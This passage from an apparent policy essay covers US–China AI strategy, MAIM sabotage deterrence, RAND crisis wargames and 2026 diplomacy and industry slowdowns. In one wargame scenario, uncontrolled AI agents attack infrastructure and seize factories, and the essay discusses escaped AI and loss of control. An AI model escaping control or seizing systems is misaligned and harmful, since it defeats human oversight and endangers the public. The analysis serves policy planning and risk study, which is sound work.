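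The United States would meanwhile improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and build resilience throughout society. Resilience is the centre of the strategy and includes protected power grids and hospitals, defended data centres, much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and work on controlling AI. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a series of separate emergencies, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a system that causes harm spontaneously. Attacking another great power's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

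This strategy requires large public spending and giving up sabotage as an official option. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't dispel much suspicion, because the two countries trust each other so little. As with a promise Russia might have made in 1914, a government can break its pledge when the balance of power shifts, and it has the most reason to do so when the stakes are highest. Continued investment could also undermine the reassurance, since one country's effort to avoid falling behind looks to the other much like an effort to win.

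Restraint would be easiest to maintain if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, because neither country would face a sudden loss of power and each could make concessions along the way. Mazarr argues that intelligence, reassurance and resilience would also reduce the shock if a more dangerous moment arrived. They might, but pledges made in calmer times would be hardest to keep then.

### Freedom of Action

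In September 2026 RAND published "Freedom of Action," a strategy for people who don't know which of these assumptions to believe. As Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 473*, the United States would commit resources now to keep many choices available later. The strategy's stated purpose is to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with its agency intact.

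The strategy has four parts. First, the government would invest in AI safety, human control and sharing the benefits of AI. Second, it would learn to track advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, and develop technology for verifying possible agreements. Third, it would overhaul national security institutions. Fourth, it would help citizens, companies and officials respond to disruption, including through emergency plans. The first two parts closely resemble the prerequisites that *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) set out in March. These are conditions in which people can live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build those conditions.

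RAND compares seven strategies that the United States might eventually choose. The country could lead AI development and suppress others' efforts, develop safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare for AI through voluntary commitments and better recovery from accidents. It could instead seek a verified global moratorium, or stop its own most advanced work and use every available means to stop everyone else's. If prevention failed, it could build protected settlements where some people might survive. Finally, it could accelerate AI development and rely on competition to make AI safe.

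| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is seriously dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development makes more sense |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Negotiate limits | Limits require coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage and keep it? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
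| Can a country suppress rival programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Countries can press ahead without fear of others |

Much of the argument about MAIM concerns facts that nobody yet knows, as the table shows. MAIM's supporters answer yes to the last question, and believe rivals will at least fear that the answer to the question above it is yes. RAND's version of deterrence is less mutual than MAIM, since the United States would halt its own most advanced work and then enforce limits on foreign projects. The halt might reassure a rival about American superintelligence, but the enforcement might make it fear American force.

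Clark takes the main message to be that the United States needs to spend a lot of money, and thinks current US policy is closest to acceleration. The larger weakness of keeping options open is that some options exclude others. Data centres that can survive an attack are harder for foreign inspectors to monitor, and the longer a country develops AI at full speed, the less a later moratorium can achieve. China may also see little difference between a strategy to "secure geopolitical advantage" and a bid for dominance. Keeping options open is useful only if the government notices when one is about to become unavailable and is ready to choose.

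### What defenders of MAIM answer

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotaging a dangerous project is relatively easy. If they are right, Mazarr's pledges would remove the threat from official doctrine, but each country could still attack and would still be tempted to in a crisis. The commitment problem supports this conclusion, since a country can break a promise not to attack as easily as a promise not to dominate.

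But doctrine can still affect the temptation to attack. A country that expects sabotage will hide its projects and mistake accidents for attacks, and an official policy of sabotage makes both more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that rivals will be suspicious in any case and that clear warnings are safer than secret plans. This is convincing if a government would attack anyway, but less convincing if nobody would have attacked, which is the more common case if Burdette and Demelash are right.

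A defender could make the stronger argument that a country makes its promise of restraint more believable by leaving its largest data centres exposed. In Fearon's model, a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength. Exposure is a similar limit, because a rival can damage the data centres if the country begins to exploit its lead. It stops working once the AI can defend itself or its owner can move it somewhere safe, so the rival would have to act before then.

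Loss of control is another reason for defenders to resist Rideout. If people inside the project can no longer stop an AI system, a rival's ability to disable the project's data centres might be the last safeguard. The same vulnerability would let a rival destroy a harmless project that it wrongly believed was dangerous.

The two approaches conflict less than their supporters suggest. Protecting hospitals, water systems and power grids makes a country safer from terrorists, rival states and escaped AI without making its AI projects harder to stop. A government could protect these first and leave its largest training centres exposed, at least while it tried to negotiate limits on the work done there.

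## How officials behave in exercises and what governments have done

Nobody has yet seen a government decide what to do about a rival that seems close to AGI, so MAIM and the strategies meant to replace it depend on guesses about what officials would notice, believe and dare to do. Some evidence comes from exercises in which people play those officials, and from the dealings between Washington and Beijing in 2026.

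### Advising a president about AGI

RAND runs a series of crisis exercises called "Day After AGI". Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who often act as the president's senior security advisers. They hear a briefing, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss and recommend again. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

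*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to the dominance argument. In the first round, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

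The players' recommendations depended largely on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favour obstructing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

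This is roughly what the simple two-government game would predict, since the governments' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are in. The same intelligence report can therefore lead to opposite policies, depending on which officials are making the decision.

RAND's summary of the exercise links players' beliefs to their recommendations but doesn't count how often they chose to race or negotiate. It doesn't mention sabotage, though "actions to counter China’s AI progress" could include it. Players often supported more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data, all of which would speed up American AI.

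Before choosing, the players had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. That may be unrealistic, since specialists who have had years to study the question still disagree. The company's claim also came with a request for help, as did OpenAI's 2017 warning about a Chinese AGI project. Officials who can't test such a claim themselves have to rely on a company that benefits if they believe it.

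RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

### An attack with no known author

Another scenario in the series begins with a cyberattack that seizes control of vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. Players don't know at first who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

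In every run, the players' preferred response depended on who or what they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China to join an international coalition. If an AI system had escaped, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options.

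The problem would also arise under MAIM. If a large training run failed mysteriously, the owner might suspect a rival state, a software fault or the AI itself. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence requires proof of who was responsible, but the exercise suggests uncertainty about an attack can lead officials to confront the country whose help they most need. Some measures in the exercise were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

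These exercises are weaker evidence of how officials behave than their format suggests. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, seven were current or former senior government decision-makers, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in one group had government experience, but only one of the twelve players in another did.

### Intelligence Rising

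RAND's players advise only the American side. In Intelligence Rising, a longer game that researchers began developing in 2018, teams play rival governments and AI companies trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Stealing a rival's model weights or algorithms was among the most common moves in the exercises. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left no single winner. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable.

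In the games, the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which is the finding most relevant to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a follower to attack the leader, while Burdette and Demelash think attacks to preserve a monopoly are more likely. The finding fits the first view better. But a game may exaggerate the temptation to attack. If it ends soon after someone deploys the decisive system, a losing team has little reason to save its forces or worry about the years after a war. The players also know that the AI in the game is transformative, whereas real leaders may doubt it until very late.

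Cooperation was possible but difficult. Governments usually had to impose it on companies, and deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Good outcomes nearly always depended on coordination between rivals.

The experience made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now consider it critical to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such guarantees would face Fearon's commitment problem.

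The findings are what the three senior facilitators recalled about the games when an outside expert interviewed them, and they don't include a count of how often each thing happened. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so the recurring storylines may partly reflect its rules and what the organisers wanted players to learn.

### What role-play can and cannot show

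Girven says RAND's exercises are meant for preparation, not prediction. Smith and colleagues similarly see games as a way to explore a problem when nobody knows which factors matter or how they are related. Games are good at showing what information officials will ask for and what they will disagree about. A government can act on those findings without knowing how often officials would make each choice.

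Exercises are much less useful for estimating the chance of an attack. Even if all six Two Moonshots groups had recommended the same policy, the true share of such groups that would do so could be as low as about 60%, by the usual statistical standard. Players also choose under unusual conditions. Designers write the options, nobody dies if a player is wrong, and a two-hour discussion leaves out months of lobbying, intelligence reports and domestic politics.

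RAND's designers also wrote China's actions in these scenarios, so the exercises can't show whether Chinese leaders would back down after a warning, retaliate for sabotage or accept inspections. In Intelligence Rising, players act as China's leaders, but they may follow a simplified idea of what those leaders want.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Governments' actions outside exercises have real consequences, but governments may describe the same meeting differently. President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more practical strategic dialogue. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which lists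 agreements on aircraft, beef and rare earths, doesn't mention AI.

The American and Chinese governments both reported a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China promoted. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House also announced agreement on Iran and North Korea, but Chinese statements confirmed neither. An American account of a meeting with Xi therefore does not by itself establish what China agreed to.

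The Washington summit in September produced a firmer result. The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents on the 25th, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment. By the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments had said they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications.

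The White House also said that the two countries would use the term "super intelligence" for AI and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on its risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Because the administration also uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, the dialogue will not necessarily focus on the capability at issue here.

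An incident channel would be useful in a case like Robot Insurgency. If an escaped AI system attacked American networks, Washington could ask Beijing whether Chinese networks were under attack too, and warn it that the system was spreading. But a channel alone doesn't oblige either government to report an accident or tell the truth about one. The superpowers opened a hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited missile defence. A similar delay might be far too long if AI companies automate their research.

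The leaders' public remarks differed in tone. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Trump had told reporters earlier that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

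These remarks resemble the example in which two governments disagree about the danger and both end up racing. But a speech is weak evidence of what a leader believes. Xi can call for human control while Chinese companies work on models that train themselves, and Trump can dismiss catastrophe in public while officials prepare for it.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also mentioned other safeguards.

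Bessent described the agreement in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", and the other covers only the launch of "major" operations. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after a general has ordered an attack would be acceptable under the second version but probably not under the first. Xi's call for human control is too general to confirm either version.

Even the stricter version covers only military uses of AI. Countries could still automate AI research or build superintelligence, as long as people approved the military decisions.

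Trump and Xi may meet once more this year. Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump Announces Meeting with Xi Jinping at the G20 Summit in Miami") reported on 5 December that Trump expects to see Xi at the summit in mid-December. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting, since the two leaders did not finish a planned set of cuts in Shenzhen.

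### Tighter controls on chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. They are meant to close a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company could train a model on chips that had never entered China.

A long lead in chips doesn't seem to guarantee an equally long lead in models. The most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. But Raschka estimated that Chinese models were only about three months behind the best public American ones.

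Export controls on chips slow China, and the United States gives up only sales. They may give American companies more room to slow down, as Amodei hopes. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than one that depends on a few well-known factories. If the two countries later wanted to limit training, they might have to count chips that China had started making because of the controls.

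Anthropic itself decided not to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. This restricts access to its finished models but doesn't limit what it builds.

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, the two governments can agree on rules for using AI while each tries to build the best system. This is plausible for a rule about who approves an attack. A limit on automated research would be much harder to combine with competition, because a country would use that research to keep its lead.

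### The employees' letter and Anthropic's delay

Some of the strongest pressure for restraint has come from people who build AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support work on these tools without deciding that a slowdown was needed now.

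Amodei's call for a slowdown followed in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but Trump played down the need for one. After Amodei proposed a federal law in November, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is somewhat persuasive when a leading company helps design a law, but less so when the company restrains only itself.

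Anthropic has begun to do that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

In the response to Amodei that also contains Lifland's call for a pause, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% of its length. The effect would be small because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one that would have started in November. Chips that are not training the new model can run other experiments, and other companies don't have to wait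 at all.

About 120 such delays, at three days each, would be needed to postpone dangerous capabilities by one year, the least that Amodei thinks alignment research needs. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights harder to steal. The delay also shows that a company can interrupt its largest project without waiting for a government or a rival.

Anthropic's other experiment is more directly about automated research. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, the wait sets progress back by a little over one day. If it makes research 80% faster, the setback is about six days. METR measured an 80% gain between two of Anthropic's models, but only on a single task. The restriction slows the company more as AI gets better at AI research, but 14 days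 is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

### What anyone has given up

| Step in 2026 | Who accepted it | Effect on automated research or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | No limit |
| "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Both governments, according to the White House | No limit |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Both governments, according to Bessent | Limits only military use |
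| Tighter chip controls | The United States imposed them on China | Slow China but not the United States |
| Delay of the next training run | Anthropic | Postpones one run by at least six weeks |
| Wait before using new models for capabilities research | Anthropic | Delays part of automated research by 14 days per model |

No government step in the table gives up any part of either capability. Two other steps do, but they are temporary, and one company can reverse both. Similarly, in China, *Qiushi* warned about human survival without calling for slower development, and Xi has appealed for human control without specifying anything that Chinese companies must stop doing.

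This is only weak evidence that states find these capabilities especially hard to give up. The diplomacy has lasted less than seven months, and neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on training. The talks so far show that the rivals are willing to discuss AI, but not how either would respond if offered a limit it could verify.

There is also little sign of the threats MAIM depends on. Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, or publicly accused the other of doing so. Bessent's complaint about cyberattacks concerns what people do with Chinese models, not attacks on American training projects. The chip controls obstruct Chinese AI openly, through trade law, and do not damage anything China has built.

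The lack of public accusations or threats doesn't rule out sabotage or private threats. Either government could warn the other privately, perhaps through the new incident channel. Such a warning could deter the other side without anyone outside the two governments knowing that MAIM had become a policy.
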